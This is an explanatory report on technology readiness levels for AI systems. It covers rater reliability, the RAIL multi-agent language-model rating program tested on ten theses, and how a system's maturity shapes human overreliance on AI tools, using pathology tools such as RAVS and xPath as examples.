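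That 0.90 measures the reliability of the average of all ten ratings. Averaging cancels much of the disagreement, so a single rater is less reliable. If the average of *k* raters has reliability *R*, the reliability of one rater is *R* / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*). For the second round this gives 0.90 / (10 − 9 × 0.90), or about 0.47, and for the first round 0.25. Salvador-Carulla and colleagues use a guideline that rates anything below 0.5 as poor. By the same formula, the average of three second-round raters has a reliability of about 0.73, which is a good reason to use three reviewers instead of one.

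Practice may also explain part of the improvement between rounds, because the second group again included the four experienced raters. Clearer summaries probably helped too, but reviewers of published articles can't have the articles rewritten. They can more easily adopt the new checklist, which distinguishes more clearly between level 6, a pilot in conditions close to real use, and level 7, use by the intended people in the real setting.

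### When developers rate their own systems

Readiness assessments are partly subjective and therefore need experienced experts, according to *Use of Generative AI Artifacts to Teach Technology Readiness Assessments*. The developers of an AI-enabled system usually have the most experience with it, but they also gain the most from a high readiness level.

No published study seems to have measured how much this biases their ratings. The closest evidence is the GAO's finding about US weapon programmes, which shows that overrating happens but not how common it is or whether the developers caused it.

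In two of the 11 studies that Salvador-Carulla and colleagues found, the researchers had rated the technology described in their own article. A 2021 innovation prize in Guatemala had a better procedure, in which applicants rated their own inventions before a government team and outside judges rated them. Comparing the applicants' levels with the judges' would be a direct way to measure bias. But a gap wouldn't always mean that the applicants had exaggerated, because they might know about a successful trial that the judges had not seen.

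An independent team can also protect against a less obvious bias, in the choice of which technologies to rate. GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) makes choosing the team part of the first step, before anyone identifies the critical technologies. The order matters because a system takes the level of its weakest essential part. Developers who draw up the list themselves can raise the system's level by leaving out an untested part, even if they overrate nothing on the list.

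### Language models as raters

Rating more than a thousand papers by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. Early methods mostly estimated the maturity of whole fields from publications and patents. According to *RAIL*, one such method sorted 136 technology trends into three maturity bands with 84.9% accuracy. Three bands may suit an investor choosing which fields to watch, but they can't give the readiness level of a particular product.

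Betancourt, Coral and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that estimates a TRL by asking the user questions. They fine-tuned two language models, LLaMA 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, on about 2,500 examples related to TRLs. *RAIL* reports that the assistant matched the experts' level exactly for four of eight prototypes, was within one level for three, and was off by more than one level for the remaining one.

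With only eight prototypes, the true rate of exact matches could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 84%. It would help to know how often two experts agree on the same prototypes. If they agree on only half, an assistant that also matches on half is doing as well as anyone could expect. How serious the three near misses are depends on whether any of them confused level 6 with level 7. Both models are several generations old, so newer ones might do better.

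A language model can also judge individual criteria and leave the level to a fixed rule. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) compared a model's judgements with an expert's on 447 readiness criteria across three papers. They agreed on 96.6%, but kappa was only 0.744. Together, these figures imply about 87% agreement by chance, as can happen when most criteria have the same answer. Disagreement on only about 15 criteria is still encouraging, but the comparison covered separate criteria, not TRLs, and a mistake on one important criterion could change a level.

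### How RAIL sets a level

In *RAIL*, Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez describe a program of the same name that divides the work of assigning readiness levels among several language-model agents, each with its own instructions. They designed its unified scale so that a person or a language model can apply it to a written description alone. A system's level depends largely on the environment in which it has worked, because authors usually report that environment. Plans don't count towards the level, and a system doesn't inherit the level of a ready-made model it uses. Level 9 also requires someone to monitor the system and a process for retraining it or acting on feedback.

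One agent looks only at this evidence and proposes a level. Six others each look for a stated gap in one area:

- the specification of the task
- the existence of the data and access to them
- the quality of the data
- the legal right to use them
- any expert knowledge the task requires
- the choice and testing of the algorithm

Each of the six agents returns a cap, the highest level its area allows. The cap is 9 if there is no stated gap, 6 for a moderate gap and 4 for a serious one. An agent that sets a cap below 9 must quote the passage that justifies it. None of the seven agents sees the others' answers.

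Ordinary code then combines the results:

*L* = min(*e*, *c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃, *c*₄, *c*₅, *c*₆, *r*)

Here *e* is the level from the evidence agent and *c*₁ to *c*₆ are the six caps. The last term, *r*, is 7 if the use is regulated and the description mentions no certification, and 9 otherwise. A chief agent then reviews everything and proposes its own level, *v*. The final level is min(*v*, *L*), so the chief agent can lower the result but not raise it.

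Suppose the four hospitals from the earlier example publish an article about their deterioration alarm. They describe three years of routine use, regular monitoring and a plan for retraining that they already follow, so the evidence agent proposes 9. They also mention that the training data include only 40 patients on dialysis. The data-quality agent quotes that sentence and returns 6, while the other five return 9. Medicine is regulated and the article mentions no certificate, so *r* is 7. The result is

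*L* = min(9, 9, 9, 6, 9, 9, 9, 7) = 6

If the chief proposes 8, the level stays at 6. If it proposes 5, the level falls to 5.

If the hospitals leave out the sentence about dialysis patients, the level rises to 7, although the alarm is no safer. The level rises because the six agents must treat missing information as neutral. Vasquez and colleagues adopted this rule because, in their early trials, a single model tended to invent gaps in areas that a description didn't mention. But the rule also gives developers who want a high level a reason to leave out weaknesses.

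Certification is the exception, because leaving it out of a description lowers the level. The interview study of the Blood Utilization Calculator doesn't mention regulatory approval. If RAIL treated that use as regulated, it could rate the calculator no higher than 7, whereas Bach and colleagues rated it 8. A human reviewer could look for a certificate elsewhere or find out whether the hospital needed one, but RAIL uses only the description it receives.

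### The test on ten theses

Vasquez and colleagues tested RAIL on ten master's and doctoral theses from one research centre in Mexico, mostly about robotics and computer vision. The program received each thesis's title, abstract and conclusions, plus another language model's summary of the experiments. For comparison, a single model rated the theses in one step, using the original TRL, the JRC's version for AI and the unified scale separately. All four methods ran Qwen3-32B on one workstation.

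| Method | Mean level | Range | Theses at level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original TRL, single model | 4.7 | 4 to 6 | 0 |
| JRC version, single model | 6.2 | 4 to 7 | 6 |
| Unified scale, single model | 4.7 | 3 to 5 | 0 |
| Unified scale, RAIL | 4.5 | 3 to 5 | 0 |

Averaging the levels isn't meaningful, so the last column is a better guide than the means. With the JRC version, the model put six of the ten theses at level 7, which requires a prototype working in its real setting. That is hard to believe of most of these student projects. The model's explanation for giving level 7 to a 2009 thesis was that the student's algorithm had reconstructed one real object with a real camera. The explanation included the caveat that a test on a single object leaves doubt about other objects, but the model didn't lower the level.

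Vasquez and colleagues blame this on asking for one overall judgement, in which an impressive result can outweigh a stated weakness. The JRC's loose evidence list for level 7, which accepts simulations, may also be partly responsible. The comparison between methods supports the explanation based on the JRC list, since a single model using the original TRL or the unified scale put no thesis at level 7. Most of the correction came from changing the scale. Replacing the JRC version with the unified scale lowered the mean by 1.5 levels, and replacing the single model with RAIL's agents lowered it by only another 0.2.

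The agents changed the level of two theses, both from 5 to 4. One was on detecting tomatoes. A single model judging everything at once found no gaps in it, but the same model, working as RAIL's data-quality agent, quoted a Spanish sentence in which the student admitted that the classes in the real validation set were not balanced. This matters because if 95% of the test images showed ripe tomatoes, a model that always answered "ripe" would be 95% accurate.

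Another thesis shows how a wrong judgement can lead to a reasonable level. The student put an image-analysis model on a public cloud service, and the evidence agent proposed level 7. Vasquez and colleagues consider this debatable, because a service that anyone can reach is not a trial with real users. A separate gap then capped the level at 4. Without that gap, only the chief agent could have corrected the evidence agent, and the chief never lowered a level in the ratings that Vasquez and colleagues examined. The test therefore provides no evidence that the chief adds anything.

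RAIL took about 131 seconds per thesis, compared with 22 seconds for the single model. At RAIL's speed, one such computer could rate the 1,263 papers in the 2025 intensive care review in about 46 hours, so computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

The main obstacle is that no experts had rated the ten theses, so nobody knows whether the levels RAIL assigned are right. Vasquez and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they used documents from one institution and ran one model with a single random seed. Another run might give different levels, as happened with Townes's human raters.

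RAIL is cautious, since it never gave a thesis a higher level than the single model did on the same scale. But this doesn't show that RAIL is accurate, because a program that put every thesis at level 1 would be even more cautious. To measure RAIL's accuracy, several experts would have to independently rate a larger and more varied set of systems, including some in daily use. RAIL would then have to agree with the experts as closely as they agree with each other.

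Until then, the quotations are probably more useful to a reviewer than the levels. A person can check in seconds whether a quoted sentence describes a problem, and the sentence may be one that two human raters both missed on page 90 of a thesis. A reviewer who uses RAIL this way should save the human ratings first, so that the program's answer doesn't influence them.

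## How maturity changes the way people work with an AI system

Bach and colleagues rated their 24 systems because they think a readiness level helps predict how people will work with a system in real use. They reason that the level describes the environment in which people use the system, and that this environment affects how well they work with it. If pathologists have tried the slide tool only on archived slides, its developers should expect them to behave differently in a busy department.

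This is plausible, but Bach and colleagues argue it without testing it. They list seven factors that influenced interaction in the 24 studies, such as users' attitudes and the way a system explains its output. Readiness level isn't one of them, and they never compare results between systems at low and high levels. That comparison would have been difficult because the studies measured different things. Even for the four systems at level 8, the research teams used four different methods.

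### The source behind the claim

The review cites one source for the claim that the environment affects interaction. Hartikainen, Väänänen and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Centered AI Design in Reality*, interviewed one person from each of 12 companies that develop AI in Finland. Ten of the companies had fewer than 250 employees, and their products included customer service chatbots and intelligent lighting. The interviews covered the early phase of development, when a company plans a product, gathers requirements and designs it.

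The main finding was that users had little part in that phase. Eleven of the 12 companies left them out of early testing. In ten companies, the people who built the AI worked separately from those who designed the user's experience. One interviewee said that once the machine learning is ready, a software developer adds the screens and the AI team's job is over.

The study doesn't show that people work differently with a system in different environments. It didn't observe any users, and it didn't compare laboratories with workplaces or early systems with late ones. It does support the second claim Bach and colleagues cite it for, that developers usually work in isolation from users. The claim about environments may still be true, but it needs other evidence.

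### What changes between level 4 and level 9

A system's maturity can affect how people such as pathologists work with it only through things they notice, because they don't experience the readiness level itself. At least six of these things tend to change as a system moves up the scale.

| | Typical at TRL 4 | Typical at TRL 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Volunteers, sometimes students | Everyone whose job involves the system, including those who would rather not use it |
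| Stakes | A wrong answer harms nobody | A wrong answer can injure or kill |
| Time pressure | The researchers decide how long a session lasts | The day's workload decides |
| Fit with existing work | One task on the researchers' computer | One of several systems, with interruptions |
| Output | Frequent errors, and changes whenever developers revise the model | Rarer errors, and few changes between updates |
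| Length of use | About an hour | Months or years |

These are tendencies rather than parts of the definitions. A laboratory study can impose a tight time limit, and a finished product may have only a few enthusiasts as users. Two systems at the same level can therefore put people in very different situations.

### A robot that students liked

The review's clearest example of the difference users make is a robot that Wilson, Tickle-Degnen and Scheutz (2020) developed to help people with Parkinson's disease sort their medicines. Bach and colleagues report that the results were mainly positive when students tried it, but that many unforeseen problems appeared when the intended users did.

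Ten people with Parkinson's disease used the robot, filled in a 19-item questionnaire and gave interviews. The robot sorted medicines differently from the way they did, and their own methods varied from person to person. They found the mismatch confusing and doubted that they would use the robot every day. Its speech, shape and size bothered them too. The students probably had no routine of their own for the robot to disturb, so they could not have revealed the main problem.

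This case shows the effect of changing the users, not of maturity as a whole, because the robot was still a prototype when the patients tried it. A rater should give the students' test little weight. Level 6 requires conditions close to real use, and a test without patients lacks an essential part of them.

Volunteers also differ from eventual users in their attitudes to AI. In the study of the burnout chatbot, people who distrusted AI were likely to see the chatbot's kindness as manipulative, while people with a very positive view of AI might rely on it too much. Someone who volunteers for an AI study is probably more curious about AI than the average nurse. Early studies may therefore overstate how much a whole ward will trust a system, and managers may not meet distrustful users until the system becomes compulsory.

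### Stakes, time and a certificate

Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Higher stakes should reduce it because they give people more reason to check. Ajenaghughrure, Sousa and Lamas studied 25 drivers who could choose between an automated system and manual control. Bach and colleagues report that the drivers relied on the system significantly more when there was no risk than when the risk was high or very high. A laboratory test in which nothing can go wrong may therefore overestimate how much people will rely on the system later.

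Time pressure has the opposite effect. Bach and colleagues warn that staff in a busy hospital may accept a recommendation by default, especially when the system reports high confidence in it. A doctor in a crowded emergency department has good reason to check the recommendation but little time to do so. The readiness level doesn't show which effect will be stronger, because that depends on the job. Staff might check one level 9 system carefully in a quiet control room and barely check another in the emergency department.

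Maturity can also affect trust directly, through what users know about the system. Medical practitioners in the reviewed studies wanted approval from a regulator such as the FDA, validation in peer-reviewed journals and support from respected colleagues before they would adopt a system. A system usually gains these endorsements near the top of the scale. They make users more willing to try a good product, but can also lead them to check it less than they should. If the slide tool had won clearance from tests on archived slides alone, that clearance would give pathologists more confidence than the evidence justified.

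### When errors become rare

As developers improve a system, its errors become rarer, which makes each remaining error harder to catch. In one of the reviewed studies, mental health practitioners said they would immediately trust a system less after seeing it make a mistake. Frequent errors in a prototype remind users to check its output, but users may work with the finished product for weeks without such a reminder.

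Suppose a pathologist reads 40 cases a day. An early version of the slide tool is wrong in one case in 20, or twice a day, and the pathologist catches 90% of these errors. The finished version is wrong in one case in 2,000, or once every 50 working days. By then the pathologist has stopped expecting errors and catches only 20% of them.

| | Errors by the tool per 1,000 cases | Share the pathologist accepts | Errors that reach a report |
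|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| Finished version | 0.5 | 80% | 0.4 |

Overreliance has risen from 10% to 80%, yet patients are more than ten times safer. A hospital that looked only at overreliance would wrongly conclude that the finished tool was more dangerous. But the hospital now depends heavily on the tool staying accurate. If a new scanner raised the error rate back to one case in 20 and the pathologist's overreliance stayed at 80%, 40 errors per 1,000 cases would reach a report, eight times as many as with the early version.

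Models that analyse tissue can malfunction when a laboratory changes the manufacturer of its dyes, cuts its samples to a different thickness or has dust on the scanner glass (Linköping University, 2022). Users who have learned where a tool tends to fail may have to learn this again after each such change, and usually nobody tells them that anything has changed.

### What an hour with a system can't show

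Most research on interaction covers a single session or a short period, so Bach and colleagues could not include length or frequency of use among their seven factors. They name this as a gap in the research. Trust after an hour may not reliably predict trust after a year, because people's habits change as they get used to a system.

Martin Lindvall, of Linköping University and the medical technology company Sectra, observed that most pathologists using an AI search tool at first looked at its suggestions but ignored them, then used them more as they gained confidence. A researcher would have found too little reliance during the first few slides, and might have found too much a long time later.

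Skill takes longer still to change. A pathologist who lets a tool search for tumour cells gets less practice at searching, and a trainee who always has the tool may never learn to search well without it. This matters when the tool fails or the network goes down. Loss of skill could build up over years at level 9 and would not show up in a study of a prototype. None of the outcomes that Bach and colleagues list for the 24 studies tracks loss of skill over time.

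Users also find their own uses for a system, sometimes well before it is a finished product. With a system that the review rates at level 4, some pathologists used a map that developers had designed for judging the model's performance to decide which tissue to look at again. Early tests can reveal some of these unplanned uses if researchers let participants work as they like.

### Two pathology tools with opposite results

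Bach and colleagues point out a conflict between two studies of tools for pathologists. Rapid Assisted Visual Search (RAVS), which the review puts at readiness level 4, made its users 35% more efficient, while xPath, at level 6, added 1 minute and 17 seconds to each case. The original studies show that this pair can't support the conclusion that working with AI gets slower as systems mature.

*Rapid Assisted Visual Search* (Lindvall and Lundström, 2021) reports that six pathologists took less time to look for cancer in lymph nodes from colon cancer surgery when they used the RAVS tool, and that the quality of their work did not fall. The pathologist first sees an overview of the tissue, and the tool then marks several suspicious areas. If the pathologist finds nothing there, the sample counts as free of cancer. Users can ignore the suggestions at any time and examine all the tissue as usual.

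*Improving Workflow Integration with xPath* (2020) describes an AI system for grading meningiomas, which are tumours of the membranes around the brain. Pathologists grade these tumours from I to III by weighing several criteria, including the number of dividing cells. xPath suggests a grade and shows which criterion decided it, along with the evidence for each of eight criteria. The pathologist can approve, reject or question each piece of evidence, and xPath updates the suggested grade accordingly.

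| | RAVS | xPath |
|---|---|---|
| Level in the review | 4 | 6 |
| Task | Finding cancer in lymph nodes | Grading brain tumours on eight criteria |
| Participants | 6 pathologists | 12 pathology professionals, 8 of them residents |
| Unit of time | One section of tissue | One case |
| Effect on time | 35% more efficient | 7 min 13 s instead of 5 min 56 s, or 22% longer |
| Effect on quality | Maintained | 17 of 20 grades correct, against 7 of 12 without it |

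The task alone could explain the difference in speed. Linköping University quotes Lindvall as saying his team chose lymph nodes because pathologists had described the work as relatively easy but tedious. Inside Precision Medicine's *AI Boosts Positive Lymph Node Detection in Breast Cancer* reports on a Dutch study of another system, in which pathologists with AI assistance checked lymph nodes much faster, needed fewer additional stains and found more of the cancer. Grading a tumour involves more judgement, so a fast search saves less time.

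The tools also required different work from their users. RAVS lets a pathologist skip the unmarked tissue, which probably accounts for most of the time saved. Participants in the xPath study followed their usual routine and then checked the AI's findings. One explained that the system took longer because a disputed cell needed a closer look. A tool at any readiness level could use either design.

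It is also uncertain whether the two systems were two levels apart. The xPath participants worked over a remote connection on small "virtual cases" that the researchers had cut from larger slides. A real case has more than ten slides and takes a resident about an hour. The test slides came from the same medical centre, so the study doesn't show how well the tool would work on another laboratory's slides. Level 6 requires large, realistic problems, so level 5 is easier to defend for xPath. RAVS might also be above level 4, since its intended users tried it too.

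Maturity could still affect speed in a way that neither study tested. A hospital can responsibly let pathologists skip unmarked tissue only if it knows that the tool rarely misses a tumour, and it learns this from the tests at higher levels. Better evidence would then save time even if the software stayed the same. Skipping tissue would also remove a check, so any tumour the tool missed would be more likely to go undetected.

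### Less effort, more time and a new kind of mistake

The xPath study is more useful by itself than as half of that comparison, because participants took longer with xPath but felt that it required much less effort. On a seven-point scale, they rated the effort at 0.91 with xPath and 3.67 with the ordinary viewer. The lowest rating on the published scale is 1, so the report must contain an error. Still, participants probably did find xPath easier, since the gap is large and they also said that it reduced their workload.

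Participants got 85% of their grades right with xPath and 58% with the viewer. The researchers conclude that xPath made grading more accurate, but the sample is too small to be sure. If all 32 grades were independent, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The grades weren't independent, because several came from the same person.

All three mistakes with xPath were due to overreliance. The participants spent most of their effort on the evidence the AI had found and missed features it had not detected. One said, "I got caught up in looking at the boxes" and forgot to examine the whole case. Another looked only at the suggested areas and would have checked the rest with more time. The participants were trained and knew they were taking part in a test, so the same thing could easily happen at the end of a long shift.

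The sessions also included a case in which the pathologist and xPath worked well together. The number of dividing cells in a set area decides between grades II and III, with the boundary at 20. xPath did most of the tedious counting and found 19. The pathologist judged this too close to the boundary to rely on, kept looking, found five more and chose grade III.

### How users change the system

The way people work with an AI system can also affect its maturity, because user feedback can determine what developers build and whether it moves up the readiness scale.

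Pathologists helped shape both RAVS and xPath. They helped choose the task for RAVS by naming work that bored them. Before building xPath, its developers learned that pathologists wanted to see the evidence for a grade and were used to checking trainees' work, so they designed the tool to let pathologists check the AI in the same way. One participant later compared xPath to "a first-year resident marking everything", and participants thought it fitted their work better than the ordinary viewer did.

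Selective adoption makes comparisons between readiness levels harder to interpret. Suppose users rate ten prototypes at 6 out of 7 and another ten at 3, for a mean of 4.5. Hospitals then adopt eight of the popular prototypes and two of the unpopular ones, so the mean rating of the adopted systems is 5.4. A reviewer who compared prototypes with mature products would find that people prefer the mature ones, although no system improved as it moved up the scale.

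Bach and colleagues recommend involving users as early as possible, ideally from TRL 1. Most of the companies that Hartikainen and colleagues interviewed had reasons not to, mainly a lack of resources. Five of the 12 also thought it was enough to involve the client, the organisation that buys the system. One interviewee, a management consultant, thought it was "pretty pointless" to ask users what kind of chatbot they would like before knowing whether it was technically possible.

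Waiting to involve users can be reasonable. An interviewee from another company reported that AI projects often end because the data can't produce the results the client needs. Discussing such a project takes nurses away from patients, and nurses who have seen several projects fail may not volunteer for the next one. At level 1, the project may not have an application yet, so nobody knows who the users will be.

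The argument that the client can represent the users is much weaker. In a hospital, the client may be a purchasing manager who will never carry the phone that sounds the alarm. The manager may want fewer staff on each shift, while the nurses want fewer false alarms. Hartikainen and colleagues warn that a system designed this way may meet the client's needs but not the users'.

Developers can also be wrong about what users want to know. Five of the companies deliberately hid the AI in many situations, and one interviewee claimed that users care only about the results. In two of the studies that Bach and colleagues reviewed, medical users preferred to see a system's limitations alongside its strengths. The companies and the medical users were thinking of different products, and someone asking a chatbot about a late parcel may well not care how it works. But a pathologist who doesn't know that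 a tool was trained on few examples of a rare tumour has no reason to look harder for that tumour.

A sensible compromise is to involve users more as the system matures. At levels 1 and 2, a researcher can learn a lot by spending a day watching people do the job and asking what makes it difficult. This takes almost none of the users' time and would still be useful if the first technical idea failed. At level 3, a few users can react to sample outputs, including some that the team has written by hand. Five of the Finnish companies already used quick prototypes, visualisations or simulated examples for early tests, so showing these to a few users as well would add little work. Larger tests can wait until level 4, when there is a working system. The Human Readiness Level scale follows a similar order, with representative users testing the design in real operation at level 7 of that scale.

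Early involvement also makes people less typical as users. Someone who has advised on a system for two years knows its weaknesses and may feel partly responsible for its success. Their advice is still valuable, but the team needs new people for the tests at levels 6 and 7.

### What to measure at each level

Sixteen of the 24 studies in Bach and colleagues' review used only subjective measures, such as interviews and questionnaires about trust. Seven combined these with objective measures, such as the time a task took, and one used only an objective measure.

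Subjective measures alone can mislead. Forty people who controlled a swarm of small drones found physical controls more mentally demanding than digital ones, but their heart rates showed no increase in mental load. Bach and colleagues also cite an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which people performed worse with the kinds of decision support they liked and trusted most, so a team that asked only about preferences would have chosen the wrong design.

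Different measures suit different stages, because the important questions change.

| TRL | Main question | Suitable measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | Does this problem matter to the people who do the job? | Observation and interviews; time and errors without AI, as a baseline |
| 3 to 4 | Do people understand the output? | Questions about what it means; decisions on stored cases before and after seeing it |
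| 5 to 6 | Can the intended users work well with it in realistic conditions? | Time and accuracy; responses to deliberate errors; workload, both reported and physical |
| 7 to 8 | Does it fit into ordinary work? | Logs of accepted, rejected and ignored outputs; observation of interruptions and workarounds |
| 9 | What happens in the long run? | Outcomes for patients or the public; use outside the intended purpose; regular tests of skill without the system |

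It is easy to forget to measure how well people perform before an AI system is introduced, and this baseline is hard to recover later. For example, once everyone on a ward uses an alarm, nobody can measure how quickly the same nurses noticed a deteriorating patient without it.

From level 5 upwards, the most informative measures are probably two rates that compare users' decisions with the right answers:

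overreliance rate = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

underreliance rate = correct outputs rejected / all correct outputs

Many studies report only how often users accept the output, which combines acceptance of correct output with acceptance of wrong output. Suppose a system makes 200 recommendations on each of two wards, and on each ward 180 are correct and 20 are wrong.

| | Correct ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Acceptance | Overreliance | Underreliance |
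|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A | 170 | 2 | 86% | 10% | 6% |
| Ward B | 154 | 18 | 86% | 90% | 14% |

Both wards accept 86% of the recommendations, but the staff on ward A catch nearly every error and those on ward B catch almost none, so the acceptance rate alone doesn't show how well staff judge the recommendations. The rate of about 49% for the Blood Utilization Calculator could mean that clinicians rejected recommendations that didn't suit their patients, or that they ignored good advice.

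Overreliance becomes harder to measure as a system improves. If one recommendation in 200 is wrong, a hospital has to establish the right answer for 4,000 recommendations to find 20 errors. A laboratory can avoid this work by planting errors in the test cases. But participants who find that one answer in ten is wrong will start checking more carefully than they would at work, so the test will probably underestimate overreliance.

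### A study that could isolate maturity

Researchers can randomly assign several of the conditions that change with a system's readiness level, but not the level itself, because that depends on the system's history.

Suppose the company behind the slide tool has kept an early prototype. Researchers recruit 48 pathologists who have used neither version and randomly assign half to the prototype and half to the finished tool. All of them outline tumours in breast tissue, spending one day in a simulation and another in their own department, in random order. On both days the researchers mix in ten archived slides on which the tool's outlines are wrong. A colleague without the tool also reads every current patient's slides, so that nobody's diagnosis depends on a prototype.

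Comparing the two groups would show the effect of the version, and comparing the two days would show the effect of the setting. To measure the effect of long use, half of those with the finished tool could keep it for a year and then repeat the test alongside pathologists who were new to it. Recruiting both trainees and consultants would show whether experience matters. Researchers would then have to repeat the whole study with another task, such as grading tumours, because a result for one task may not apply to another.

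The study would have to be large. Each group would make 240 decisions about wrong outlines on each day, but decisions by the same person tend to be alike. If the ICC between one person's decisions is 0.2, the number of decisions has to be divided by

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8

so 240 decisions carry about as much information as 86 independent ones. If the true overreliance rates were 30% with one version and 45% with the other, the study would have only slightly more than an even chance of detecting the difference. With 96 pathologists the chance would be about 83%. The studies in Bach and colleagues' review had an average of 27 participants, so most of them could not have detected even a fairly large effect of this kind.

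One part of the question would be much easier to test. Researchers could give two groups of pathologists the same finished tool and the same slides, and tell only one group that a regulator had cleared the tool. Any difference between the groups would come from knowing about the clearance. If the group that knew missed more of the tool's errors, hospitals would have a reason to train staff most carefully when a system officially becomes ready.
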